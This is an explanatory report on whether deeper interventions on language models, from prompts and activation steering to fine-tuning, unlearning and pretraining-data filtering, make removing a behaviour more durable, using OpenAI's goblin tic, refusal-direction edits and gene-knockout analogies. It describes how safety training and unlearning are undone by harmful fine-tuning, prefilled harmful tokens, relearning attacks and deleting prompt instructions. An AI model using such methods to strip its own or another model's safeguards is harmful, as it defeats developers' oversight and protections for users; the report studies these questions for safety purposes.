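# Does deeper intervention make the removal of a behaviour from a neural network more durable?

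## Where one can intervene in a model, and the claim to be tested

Behavioural removal means making a language model stop producing a given behaviour, which could be anything from helping with a biological weapon to repeating a verbal tic. Developers can instruct the model not to do it, alter the model's internal computation while it runs, train the model further, or exclude the relevant material from its training data. One might expect the methods later in this list to be more durable, meaning that the behaviour stays away longer and takes more work to bring back. This is an empirical question, and most of the relevant experiments date from 2025 and 2026.

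### How a model produces text

A language model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple processing units. Numbers called weights set the strength of the connections between units. Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer turns its input into lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer, until the last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. Activations exist only while the model works on a particular text, whereas the weights stay the same from one user to the next.

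Training sets a model's weights. In pretraining, developers have the network predict text from an enormous collection of documents, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little after each error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says this takes billions or trillions of examples, weeks or months of running time, and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result of pretraining is a base model, which is good at continuing text but not yet much of an assistant. Developers then adjust the same weights with far less data, which is called fine-tuning. They show the model worked examples or use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The way a chatbot responds to users, including most of its refusals, comes largely from this later training.

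### Four places to intervene

*AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy et al., 2026), a software toolkit from IBM Research, sorts methods of control by where they act. Write p(x; θ) for the behaviour of a model with weights θ on an input x. One can change the input, giving p(σ(x); θ), where σ is the change made to the prompt. One can alter the activations as they form, leaving the input and weights alone. Or one can replace θ with new weights θ′. The toolkit also covers methods that change how the program picks tokens from the finished probabilities, which play no part here. The scheme starts from a finished model and so leaves out pretraining data, which must be added as a further level.

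The prompt is the easiest place to intervene. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, a habit its staff traced to a reward signal. GPT-5.5 had begun training before they found the cause, so they added an instruction against the habit to the standing prompt of Codex, the company's coding tool. They also published a command that lets users remove the instruction. The fix took only a few words, and anyone who controls the prompt can undo it.

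Activation steering changes a network's activations as it runs. A researcher collects prompts that bring out a behaviour and prompts that do not, records the activations at some layer for both sets, and subtracts the second set's average from the first's to get a direction, d, in activation space. Adding d tends to strengthen the behaviour, and subtracting it tends to weaken it. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, also give a version that deletes the direction. In this version, d is scaled to length one and each activation h becomes h′ = h − d(dᵀh), which removes the part of h that points along d. Steering takes little work but requires access to the model's internals, so whoever runs the model controls whether it is applied. *Painless Activation Steering* (2025) presents it as an advantage that people can store many such directions and switch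 them on and off case by case. A geneticist might call both prompting and run-time steering knockdowns rather than knockouts, because neither changes the weights.

Prompting and steering are closely related, because a prompt works only through the activations it produces. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) treats prompting as a form of steering that acts strongly on some tokens and barely on others. This report counts steering as the deeper of the two because it changes the computation directly, but the conclusions should not depend much on that ranking.

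A change to the weights leaves nothing to switch off. Fine-tuning for refusals and unlearning (training meant to make a model lose specific knowledge or abilities) both belong at this level. A developer who kept the old weights can restore them. Everyone else has to train the model again, and who can do that depends on how it was released. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *TamperBench* that anyone may modify an open-weight model, whose weights can be downloaded, while the provider of a closed model may at most offer customers a supervised fine-tuning service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this later training as requiring moderate computing and a lot of labour. Steering can also belong at this level, because the level depends on what is changed and not on the technique's name. Deleting a direction d is a linear operation, so it can be built permanently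 into the matrices W that write to the model's activations, as W′ = W − ddᵀW. Glass and colleagues study models with exactly this edit.

Data filtering takes place before a model exists. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on text from which they had screened out documents related to biological threats. The screening used less than 1% of the computing that the training did, but a developer who discovers the problem after pretraining would have to pretrain again. There is no earlier, unfiltered copy to restore, so someone who wants the knowledge in the model has to find the missing material and train the model on it. This need not take much computing, as the longest attempts by O'Brien and colleagues took about 17 hours on two chips.

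### Three meanings of "deep"

Researchers use "deep" for at least three different things, and a method can be deep in one sense and shallow in another.

Some papers measure the depth of an intervention by layer. *KUDA* (2026), which presents an unlearning method, compares the effects of training different layers of a network. Changing layers 3 to 6, near the input, failed to remove the knowledge and badly damaged the model's other abilities, but moving to later layers did not reliably improve the results.

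Others measure depth in output tokens. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the next-token probabilities of safety-trained models and their base models at each position in harmful answers. The probabilities differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the safety training seems to have mainly changed those openings.

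A calculation in the same paper shows how little such training needs to change. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Training can reduce the first probability to zero and leave the second at one. The product is then zero, so the model never gives the answer, but it can still write the rest if given the first token. In this case, training has suppressed the behaviour without removing the machinery that can produce it.

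Qi and colleagues then fine-tuned the Llama model on 256 examples in which an answer starts out harmful and turns into a refusal. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the original model continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases and the retrained one in 2.8%. Later work also aims to extend safety deeper into a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a training scheme that makes the suppression of unsafe text 2.7 times stronger at positions 20 to 100 of a response, and *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that internal signs of harmful content, read at the right tokens, grow clearer as a response goes on. Retraining extended the Llama model's safety many tokens into a response, but it was a light adjustment to finished weights, and the model still gave way to deliberate fine-tuning on harmful data, if less readily in several of the tests.

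From here on, depth of intervention means how early in the process that produces a model's output the change occurs: in the prompt, the activations, the weights after pretraining, or the pretraining data. Qi and colleagues mention another possible meaning, a model's ability to keep its safety properties after further adaptation. That ability is better treated as an outcome, because if "deep" meant "hard to undo", deeper removals would last longer by definition and there would be nothing to test.

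### Lasting, and being hard to reverse

Durability covers both persistence and recoverability. Persistence is how well a removal survives ordinary use and later training that isn't meant to undo it. Recoverability is how easily someone can deliberately bring the behaviour back. Researchers usually measure it with a relearning test, in which they train the treated model on the removed material and track how fast the behaviour returns. Hossain and colleagues make much the same distinction between accidental tampering, where a developer adapts a model for a harmless purpose and unintentionally weakens its safeguards, and malicious tampering.

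A removal can score very differently on persistence and recoverability. Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, a small open-weight model from Google, gave harmful answers to 1.8% of a set of 330 harmful requests. After Qi and colleagues fine-tuned it on ordinary tasks (summaries of dialogues, database queries, school mathematics), the rate was between 2.0% and 2.9%. When they instead fine-tuned the original model on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers, the rate rose to 81.6%. The removal was therefore excellent by the test of persistence but very poor by the test of recoverability. Llama-2-7B-Chat reached a similar 88.9% after fine-tuning on the harmful examples, but unlike Gemma it also rose from 1.5% to 23.4% after fine-tuning on only the dialogue summaries, so a model's score on one measure is a poor guide to its score on the other.

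A treatment can also improve a model's resistance to harmless fine-tuning without improving its resistance to malicious tampering. Hossain and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a training defence called CRL. After harmless fine-tuning, its harmfulness averaged 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.35 for the undefended model. After malicious tampering, both averaged 0.85. The gain may be useful to a company that lets customers adapt a model under supervision, but a company that publishes the weights gets very little protection against a determined opponent.

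### What there is to remove

It also matters whether the developer wants to remove knowledge or a propensity. Knowledge, such as how a particular virus behaves, is precise. A propensity is a tendency to act in a certain way, such as flattering users or complying with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this difference determines where filtering works. Precise knowledge comes from a small share of the training documents, which a developer can hope to find and remove, whereas a model can be toxic or over-compliant without any particular knowledge. They offer this as speculation to reconcile their own results with less encouraging ones from other groups.

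Strictly speaking, habits of style such as overusing the word "goblin" are propensities, though they are harmless and easy to count. OpenAI wanted its model to use the word less often while still knowing what goblins are. The word "machinery" is awkward for such habits, because a model that can still write a fairy tale has everything it needs to start overusing "goblin" again.

### The argument for going deeper

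In one sense depth obviously buys durability. Delete the prompt and the instruction has gone, while a fine-tuned model stays fine-tuned. The interesting claim is stronger, and concerns what happens when later training, careless or deliberate, pushes against the removal. It rests on four premises:

1. A shallow intervention leaves in place the machinery behind the behaviour.
2. Machinery left in place is cheaper to revive than to build.
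3. A deeper intervention destroys that machinery, or prevents it from forming.
4. Nothing else in the network can do the same job.

Premise 1 is true by construction for prompts and run-time steering, since they do not change the weights. For fine-tuning, it is a finding, or at least a widely held view. Jain and colleagues (2023, quoted in O'Brien and colleagues) argued that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes a version of this in unlearning, where some neurons learn to suppress the display of knowledge that the network still holds.

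The same paper suggests testing premise 2 by retraining an unlearned model on part of the removed material and checking whether other parts come back too. If they do, the model cannot have learned them afresh. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) gives a more general reason to expect removed behaviour to return with little retraining. It describes a "rebound" in which training that opposes earlier fine-tuning quickly returns a model to what it learned in pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) attributes this to the pretraining corpus being vastly larger than the data used for alignment (the training that fits a model to its developers' intentions). It adds that "more deeply aligned" models, meaning those given more alignment training, revert faster. If this finding is right, doing more at one level is no substitute for intervening at an earlier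 one.

Premise 3 combines two claims, one about fine-tuning and one about filtering. Fine-tuning would have to find and destroy an existing mechanism, while filtering only has to stop the mechanism from forming. O'Brien and colleagues built their experiment on the hypothesis that a model which never learned something in pretraining is much harder to turn to harmful use. Filtering can still fail if the remaining documents are enough to teach the behaviour.

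Premise 4 is the easiest to overlook. When Glass and colleagues edited the refusal direction out of several models' weights and then gave the models further routine training, refusals often came back. The training had reversed at most 0.79% of the edit, so the models were evidently refusing by some other mechanism.

Comparing the effort needed to restore the behaviour in different ways shows why the argument needs all four premises. Let *r* be the effort of reviving the old machinery, *b* the effort of building it from nothing, and *s* the effort of getting the same behaviour from a substitute elsewhere in the network. After a shallow removal, restoring the behaviour takes the smallest of the three. After a successful deep removal, revival is no longer possible, so restoring the behaviour takes the smaller of *b* and *s*. Depth therefore makes a difference only when *r* is lower than both.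 Nothing is gained if the shallow method had already destroyed the machinery, if revival takes as much effort as building, if the deeper method leaves the machinery in place, or if a substitute takes as little effort as revival. Premise 4 is stricter than it has to be, because a substitute that takes more effort than revival would still leave depth some advantage. With that allowance, deeper removal lasts longer only if all four premises hold, and the gain is the difference between *r* and the smaller of *b* and *s*.

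## Knockdown and knockout: prompts and run-time steering as temporary suppression

Prompts and run-time steering do not change a model's weights, so the mechanism behind an unwanted behaviour survives them. It is less clear how easily the behaviour returns in practice, and whether this matters if the operator never stops prompting or steering. Geneticists have long distinguished lowering a gene's output (knockdown) from disabling the gene itself (knockout), and they have found that supposedly permanent changes can be less complete than they look.

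### Lowering a gene's product, or altering the gene

A gene is a stretch of DNA. A cell uses a gene by copying it into messenger RNA and then translating the RNA into a protein, which carries out the gene's function. Researchers who want to know what a gene does can interfere with the RNA or with the DNA.

RNA interference acts on a gene's messenger RNA. *Advances in CRISPR-Cas9 genome engineering* (Barrangou, Birmingham and colleagues, 2015) explains that it uses a system cells already have for regulating their genes. The researcher introduces a short RNA, about 22 letters long, that matches the target. Proteins in the cell use one strand of it as a guide to find matching messengers and cut them. The gene keeps producing new messengers, so the repression has to continue for as long as the researcher wants the effect. The repression is also seldom total, and by a common rule of thumb a reagent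 works efficiently if it lowers the amount of messenger RNA by 70 to 75%.

Morpholinos are synthetic molecules that researchers usually inject into single-cell embryos. They bind to a gene's messenger RNA and block either its translation or its splicing, the step in which the cell cuts sections out of the RNA and joins up the rest. They interfere with the gene's function without altering its sequence (Stainier, Raz and colleagues, 2017, *Guidelines for morpholino use in zebrafish*). The effect wears off by itself as the embryo's cells divide and each gets a smaller share of the morpholino. According to *Genetic Renal Diseases*, a review of work on zebrafish, the suppression typically lasts a few days at most.

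CRISPR acts on the DNA, where a guide RNA leads a protein called Cas9 to a chosen site and Cas9 cuts both strands. The cell rejoins the ends but often adds or drops a few letters by mistake. Cells read the coding part of a gene in groups of three letters, so an insertion or deletion that is not a multiple of three causes the cell to misread everything after it and usually creates an early stop signal. The cell should then destroy the faulty messenger RNA and make no working protein. Barrangou and colleagues stress that the edit is a one-time event. Even if it fails in most cells, a researcher can grow more cells from one in which it succeeded, because every daughter cell inherits the altered DNA. An animal with the edit in its eggs or sperm can pass it on to its offspring.

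El-Brolosy and Stainier (2017), in *Genetic compensation*, define a knockdown as a perturbation that reduces the amount of functional RNA or protein, and a knockout as one that "aims to ablate gene function". The tool alone does not determine which of the two a researcher has made. *RNA Interference in the Age of CRISPR* describes CRISPRi, a variant of CRISPR that temporarily lowers a gene's activity without permanently modifying the DNA. It also notes that a knockdown is sometimes the only option, because a cell that loses an essential gene dies.

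### Knockouts that are less than complete

The word "aims" in that definition matters because a knockout can leave some of the target protein in place. Smits, Ziebell and colleagues (2019), in *Biological plasticity rescues target activity in CRISPR knock outs*, examined 193 human cell lines in which CRISPR had disrupted one of 136 genes. DNA sequencing had confirmed the intended damage in every line, but about one third of the lines still made more than a tenth of the normal level of the target protein. A control experiment suggested a false-positive rate of around 8%, so measurement error can explain only a small part of this.

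The cells bypassed the damage in two ways. Some skipped the damaged section when splicing the messenger, and others restarted translation beyond the early stop signal. Both routes produced a shortened protein, which can still work. One line with a disrupted gene for DNMT1, an enzyme that maintains chemical marks on DNA, kept about 40% of the protein and had nearly normal marks. Another line, with a different deletion in the same gene, had lost almost all of those marks. Measuring the protein did not always reveal the remaining function either. In two lines with a disrupted gene for the enzyme NGLY1, instruments detected no protein, yet the cells kept 60 to 65% of the normal activity.

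Other groups have found similar results. *CRISPR-Cas9-based mutagenesis frequently provokes on-target mRNA misregulation* reports unexpected proteins in 4 of 13 commercially available knockout lines. In *Escaping from CRISPR–Cas-mediated knockout*, Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2024) review more than twenty such studies and roughly estimate that at least 30 to 50% of knockout cells or organisms make altered messengers and proteins. Some of these knockouts had misled researchers about what a gene does. Cells with a knocked-out *BUB1* gene still had a working checkpoint for cell division, which suggested that the checkpoint did not need the gene. One group then found that the cells were still making 2 to 8% of the usual protein, which was enough for the checkpoint to work. Mice died within four weeks when the whole *Rhbdf1* gene was removed, but mice with a CRISPR edit to the same gene were healthy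 and fertile because their cells made a shortened protein that worked.

An edit can therefore be permanent but incomplete, and a temporary treatment can abolish a function entirely until it wears off. Confirming the change to the DNA doesn't show how much of the function was lost or how long the loss will last.

### What carries over to networks

A network's weights are like a genome because they persist and are copied with the model. Its activations are like messenger RNA and proteins because the network makes them anew from the weights each time it runs. Prompts and run-time steering change only the activations, so they are knockdowns. Fine-tuning and weight edits change what later copies inherit, as a knockout does, but they don't necessarily disable anything.

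A morpholino's effect fades over days, whereas a model returns to its original computation as soon as the instruction or steering is removed. Any text it has already written in the conversation can still affect its output.

A more serious difference is that a network has no discrete gene for a behaviour. A gene has a known position and sequence, so a geneticist can check that an edit hit its target. The nearest thing in a network, a rough equivalent, may be a direction in activation space. Glass and colleagues deleted the refusal direction from every layer of three Llama models that had refused 96 to 98% of a set of harmful requests. The models still refused between 1 and 8%, so the direction evidently accounted for most of the behaviour in these models but not all of it. Glass and colleagues also note that some features do not lie along a line. Language models appear to represent the days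 of the week in a circle, for example, and deleting a single direction would not remove a circle. With no list of parts to check, a developer has to judge removal by what the model does. Even where such a list exists, checking only the parts can mislead, as the NGLY1 cells show.

Data filtering fits the analogy worst. A knockout starts from an organism that has the gene, or whose parents had it, and the rest of that organism's genome evolved alongside the gene. A model trained on filtered data forms all its weights without the removed knowledge, so it is closer to a species whose ancestors never had the gene than to a mutant that lost it. This is one reason to expect filtering to behave differently from any later change to the weights, and it also means that we can infer little about filtering from findings about knockouts.

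### A habit held down by a prompt

OpenAI's attempt to remove its models' habit of mentioning goblins is the clearest public example of removal by prompt. It is also useful because the company tried several remedies at different depths and described what happened. The habit was a verbal tic, which *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines as a recurrent expression "only weakly tied to local communicative need".

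In November 2025, after users complained that the newly launched GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, OpenAI staff looked into its verbal tics and first noticed that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%. The numbers rose further with GPT-5.4, and mentions of goblins were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose. Nerdy ran on a standing prompt that told the model to be a playful and wise mentor. It accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so the average Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the average response elsewhere.

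The habit came from training. OpenAI had used a reward signal to teach the model the Nerdy personality, and in 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, this signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without them. The company applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the habit spread to other contexts. As mentions rose under that prompt during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it.

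OpenAI describes a loop that could then have strengthened the tic. Training rewards answers that contain the tic, so the model produces it more often. Developers then reuse some of the model's answers as fine-tuning examples, which makes the tic more likely still. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. This fits the loop, but OpenAI's post reports no experiment that isolates the effect of the reused answers.

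A model can acquire a habit from text that another model wrote, even if the other model had the habit only because of a prompt. The genetic analogy has no good counterpart for this, because genes pass from parent to offspring by copying. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a study of how fine-tuned habits generalise, uses this route deliberately. The researchers sampled 10,000 user messages and had a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer them under an instruction to be a nerdy mentor and always include a goblin. One answer to a question about the time in Perth invokes the ancient wisdom of the goblins. The researchers kept this and the other answers that complied as training data for instilling the habit.

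OpenAI's first remedy was to retire the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. Mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4 Thinking then dropped. This removed the prompt that most reliably brought out the habit but left the model's weights unchanged. A third of the mentions had come from responses without the Nerdy prompt, and retiring the personality could not reduce those.

The underlying tendency persisted despite the drop. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI had removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data too late for GPT-5.5, so it again used the prompt to suppress the mentions. TidBITS's *ChatGPT's Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI's Fixes* (2026), quoting a report in Ars Technica, says that the instruction against goblins appears twice in the more than 3,500 words of standing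 instructions for GPT-5.5 in Codex. The instruction also covers the other creatures, and allows mentions that are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

That exception shows an advantage of a knockdown, which in genetics can likewise reduce an essential gene's product without killing the cell. But the suppression is very easy to reverse. The command OpenAI published deletes every line that mentions goblins from the user's local copy of the instructions and starts Codex with the rest. In the earlier argument's terms, the effort *r* of reviving the old machinery is close to zero.

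OpenAI offered the command to users who want to "let the creatures run free", but it published no counts with and without the instruction, so how many goblins come back is less certain. An outside test suggests that deleting the instruction does not bring goblins into every conversation. The LessWrong forum post *goblin mode 24 hours later* describes about an hour of failed attempts to elicit goblins from GPT models in simple one-question chats, both with the Codex instructions and with no standing instructions. The test was brief and informal, but it fits OpenAI's observation that the habit was especially noticeable in Codex. It also suggests that a few easy prompts are not enough to judge whether a behaviour has been removed.

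The deeper remedy may have worked, though the evidence is thin. *一夜之间，GPT-5.6来了，Codex没了，Claude急了* (July 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, reported that an OpenAI researcher had announced a fix in GPT-5.6, saying that models would now talk about goblins in moderation and only where it was cute or appropriate. The article gives no measurements. Even if the habit has gone, we cannot conclude that filtering removed it, because OpenAI also dropped the reward. OpenAI does not specify which training data it filtered either. Its staff found the examples in the fine-tuning data, so the remedy may have involved no change to pretraining.

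### What steering takes away

The steering operation h′ = h ± d shifts every activation by the same amount, while h′ = h − d(dᵀh) removes each activation's component along the unit vector d.

A layer with only two numbers is enough to show the difference. Let d = (0.6, 0.8) and suppose that on some text the layer produces h = (2, 1). The quantity dᵀh measures how far h extends along d, and here it is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting d gives (1.4, 0.2), which still extends 1 along d. Deleting the direction gives

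(2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6),

which extends 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0 along d.

Suppose another text expresses the behaviour much more strongly and produces g = (5, 5), which extends 7 along d. Subtracting d leaves 6 along d, so a strong enough prompt can overwhelm a fixed subtraction. Deletion gives (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), the same point as before. The two activations differed only in how far they extended along d, and deletion removes that difference, so later layers cannot recover from this point alone which of the two it started as. Deletion leaves the component at right angles to d unchanged.

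Within that one computation, deletion is more thorough than RNA interference usually is. For a milder effect, a developer can multiply the deleted part by a factor *a* between 0 and 1. With *a* = 0.7, the first activation's component along d would fall from 2 to 0.6, a reduction of 70%. Even after full deletion, later layers can write to the same direction again, which is why Glass and colleagues apply the operation at every layer. The network may also hold related information in other directions.

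These effects last only while the operation is running. Once it stops, the same weights produce (2, 1) and (5, 5) again. Run-time steering can therefore suppress one direction completely and still be a knockdown.

### Writing the deletion into the weights

The deletion can become permanent because it is linear. Suppose a matrix of weights W takes some input z from earlier in the network and produces the activation h = Wz. Putting this into the formula for deletion gives

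h′ = Wz − d(dᵀWz) = (W − ddᵀW)z.

The expression in brackets doesn't depend on z, so we can compute it in advance and store it as a new matrix, W′ = W − ddᵀW. This gives the same h′ for every input with no extra computation at run time. In the two-number example, if W leaves its input unchanged, W′ has the rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36). Multiplying it by (2, 1) gives (0.8, −0.6), as before.

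In a real model, many matrices add their results to a running total that passes from layer to layer. Deleting a direction from a sum is the same as deleting it from each term, so the developer has to edit every matrix that adds to the total. According to Glass and colleagues, these are typically the matrix that turns tokens into activations and two more in each layer.

Glass and colleagues conclude that steering by adding a fixed direction d, by contrast, cannot be absorbed into the weights. The new weights W′ would have to satisfy W′z = Wz + d for every z, but when z is zero the left side is zero and the right side is d. A layer that already adds a stored constant to its output could hold d in that constant, but many current language models have no such constants in the relevant places. A related edit, W′ = W + *a*ddᵀW, strengthens a direction in proportion to how much of it is already present,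 so it cannot create a behaviour whose direction is absent.

After a full deletion, dᵀW′ = dᵀW − (dᵀd)dᵀW = 0, because dᵀd = 1. The part of W that wrote along d is gone, and W′ alone is not enough to recover it, so the edit is a true knockout of the direction. The remaining refusals in the Llama models suggest that it is less certain to be a knockout of the behaviour, and ordinary fine-tuning can bring back more refusals without undoing the edit.

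Heyman and Vandeputte cite 2025 work by Dherin and colleagues indicating that the effects of prompts, steering and some light forms of fine-tuning can all be expressed mathematically as the same kind of simple update to the weights. If so, a prompt and a light fine-tune may do much the same thing to a given computation. They differ in durability because fine-tuning stores the update, while a prompt has to produce it again every time.

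### Steering is not always the stronger treatment

Steering is a deeper intervention than prompting, but so far it has often worked less well, even while it is active. Heyman and Vandeputte looked for the reason by measuring what a prompt does to a model's activations. They had a model write a response under a steering prompt, fed it the same response without that prompt, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference varied from token to token, as described earlier. Ordinary steering adds the same amount at every token, so it imitates a prompt poorly.

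They then trained a small add-on that sets the steering strength for each token based on its activations. It beat existing steering methods on three benchmarks and compared favourably with prompting on two of them. The weakness therefore seems to come from crude steering methods rather than from intervening on activations.

Steering methods that work on one model may also fail on another. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, where the original studies had used only a handful. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse. One of the methods, DoLa, tries to make answers more truthful by comparing the probabilities at a model's last layer with those at an earlier one. On a test of truthfulness, it raised the score for correct answers from 0.41 to 0.52 in the first Llama model, which belongs to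 the family on which its inventors had reported success. In the much larger Qwen 2 72B, the score fell from 0.63 to 0.46. DoLa assumes that factual knowledge emerges gradually over a model's layers, but in several models the probabilities of right and wrong answers rose sharply at the same layer, so comparing layers did little to distinguish them.

These methods try to bring out truthful answers or the ability to do a task, and none tries to delete an unwanted behaviour. Their results therefore do not show that deletion is unreliable, and Glass and colleagues cut average refusals from 90% to 6% across five models. But the results do show that a developer cannot assume a steering method that worked on an old model will work on a new one. The suppression has to be tested and perhaps rebuilt for each release, which makes it less persistent than its formula suggests.

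### If the operator never stops

One might object that it matters little whether a suppression is temporary, because it can last as long as its operator wants. An operator who adds an instruction or deletes a direction on every call can keep the behaviour away indefinitely. Geneticists can similarly give a cell DNA from which it makes its own interfering RNA, and the knockdown then continues for as long as the cell keeps making it.

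The objection is right where the operator controls access. A company that runs a model on its own computers can use steering or a prompt to stop ordinary users from getting a certain kind of answer, because they cannot access the steering or delete the prompt. The weights could still produce the behaviour, but these users have no way of running them without the treatment. A temporary measure even has some advantages here, because the company can correct a mistake within minutes and without any training.

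A company that keeps a model's weights private can still lose control of its prompts, however. OpenAI kept GPT-5.5's weights private but published the code of its Codex program, and the instructions sat on users' machines, where users could change them. They could not have changed steering applied on the company's servers. Text from a user or a web page can also sometimes override the operator's instructions, which Heyman and Vandeputte mention as a reason for interest in steering. Steering is not an instruction that such text can override, but hostile text can still push the activations in other directions, or push them further than a fixed subtraction can offset, as in the example of g.

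The operator also has to remember to reapply or update the suppression when the product or model changes. An instruction in Codex does not affect other products that use the same model, and retiring a personality from ChatGPT did not change the next model's habits. If a customer fine-tunes the model, a direction measured on the old weights may no longer be the right one to delete. A careful company can avoid these failures, but they make the suppression's persistence depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model.

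The objection fails completely when other people hold the weights. Someone who downloads an open-weight model chooses its prompt and decides whether to steer it, and so does a thief who copies a closed model's weights. Neither has to defeat the suppression, because it isn't stored in the weights. A developer who expects to release a model or worries about theft therefore has to change the weights, since an instruction or a run-time operation gives no protection in either case.

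## Recovery after the weights have been changed: fine-tuning and unlearning

A change to the weights is included when someone downloads the model, so anyone who wants the old behaviour back has to work on the model itself. Premise 2 of the argument for depth is that this takes little work, because a mechanism left in place takes less work to revive than to build. The clearest tests of this premise use unlearning, because lost facts are easier to count than lost tendencies.

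### What unlearning trains a model to do

An unlearning method usually needs two collections of text, a forget set that covers what the model should lose and a retain set that represents what it should keep.

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. It adjusts the weights θ to lower π(x), the probability that the model gives to a text x, for texts in the forget set, by minimising

L = average of log π(x) over the forget set.

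This loss has no minimum. Cutting a probability from 0.5 to 0.05 lowers its logarithm by 2.3, and so does cutting it from 0.05 to 0.005, so the training keeps changing the model long after the text has become improbable. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) point out in *BLADE* that the updates can grow without limit and destroy the model's usefulness. Developers therefore add a term for the retain set. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, use the version known as gradient difference,

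L = −L_forget + αL_retain,

where L_forget and L_retain are the usual prediction errors on the two sets and α sets how strongly the training protects the retain set.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is related to gradient ascent but gentler. It uses the ratio q of a text's current probability, π(x), to its probability under the original model. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, give the loss as the forget-set average of −(2/β) log σ(−β log q), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and β is a setting. Differentiating shows that NPO pushes log π(x) down with a strength of 2qᵝ/(1 + qᵝ), while gradient ascent has a constant strength of 1. NPO's strength also starts at 1, because q = 1 at first, but with β = 1 it falls to about 0.02 once the text has become a hundred times less probable.

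RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, has a target inside the network. Write h(t) for the activation at some chosen layer when the model reads token t, and h₀(t) for the original model's activation at the same place. The developer picks a random direction u and a size c, and trains the weights to minimise

L = forget-set average of ‖h(t) − cu‖² + α × retain-set average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖².

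The first term pulls every activation on the unwanted topic towards the same meaningless point, so later layers receive little usable information about that topic. The second term keeps activations on other topics where they were.

Circuit breaking has no fixed target. It trains activations on unwanted material to stop pointing the way they used to point:

L = forget-set average of max(0, cos(h(t), h₀(t))) + α × retain-set average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖.

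The cosine is 1 when the old and new activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, at which point the first term stops affecting training. Developers have mostly used circuit breaking to prevent harmful answers in general. A variant that Xiao and colleagues call MLP Breaking applies nearly the same loss to the parts of each layer thought to store facts.

RMU and circuit breaking both change the weights, although their losses are defined on activations. All four losses specify only what the model should compute or output on certain texts. Training can satisfy them either by destroying the stored knowledge or by preventing it from reaching the output, and nothing in the losses favours destroying it.

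### Relearning curves

A relearning test produces a curve of the treated model's accuracy, A(n), after n steps of training on the removed material. The earlier the curve climbs, the more recoverable the behaviour is. A steep curve proves little by itself, because any model improves at what it is taught, so the researcher also needs the curve of a model that never knew the material. Premise 2 is that the treated model reaches a given accuracy in fewer steps (*r*) than the never-taught model (*b*).

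Jain and colleagues based their "wrapper" account of fine-tuning on small models and artificial tasks with known rules, which let them look for the original ability inside the network. A few more steps of training on a task that needed the old ability revived it. These models were much simpler than a chatbot, so it was at first a hypothesis that the finding also applied to large models.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, compared how fast a small language model relearns a removed ability with how fast a similar model learns it for the first time. They pretrained a network of 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another of the same design on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual network to copy the English-only network's next-token probabilities, on text in both languages, until the two sets of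 probabilities almost matched. The bilingual network's outputs no longer showed any sign of Korean, and no unlearning method aims for more than this. When both networks were then trained on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual one regained the language much faster than the English-only one learned it. The same experiment with multiplication and division gave the same result, as did every learning rate tried. Since the two networks behaved alike before this retraining, the bilingual network's weights must still have held something that made relearning faster.

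### Facts that nobody taught again

Few developers can afford to train a second copy of a large model without the information to be removed. Without that copy for comparison, a relearning test cannot distinguish recovering the old information from learning it anew. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) criticises many published tests on these grounds, because they add new information to the model while testing for the old.

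Deeb and Roger tested whether unlearned facts remain in a model's weights by retraining the model on 628 of them and asking it about the other 157. They chose facts that give no clue to one another, such as the years of unrelated twentieth-century events. The model could not learn the 157 answers from the retraining data or infer them from it, so a correct answer had to come from what was already in the weights. Retraining can still bring out those answers if unlearning taught the model a general tendency not to answer such questions.

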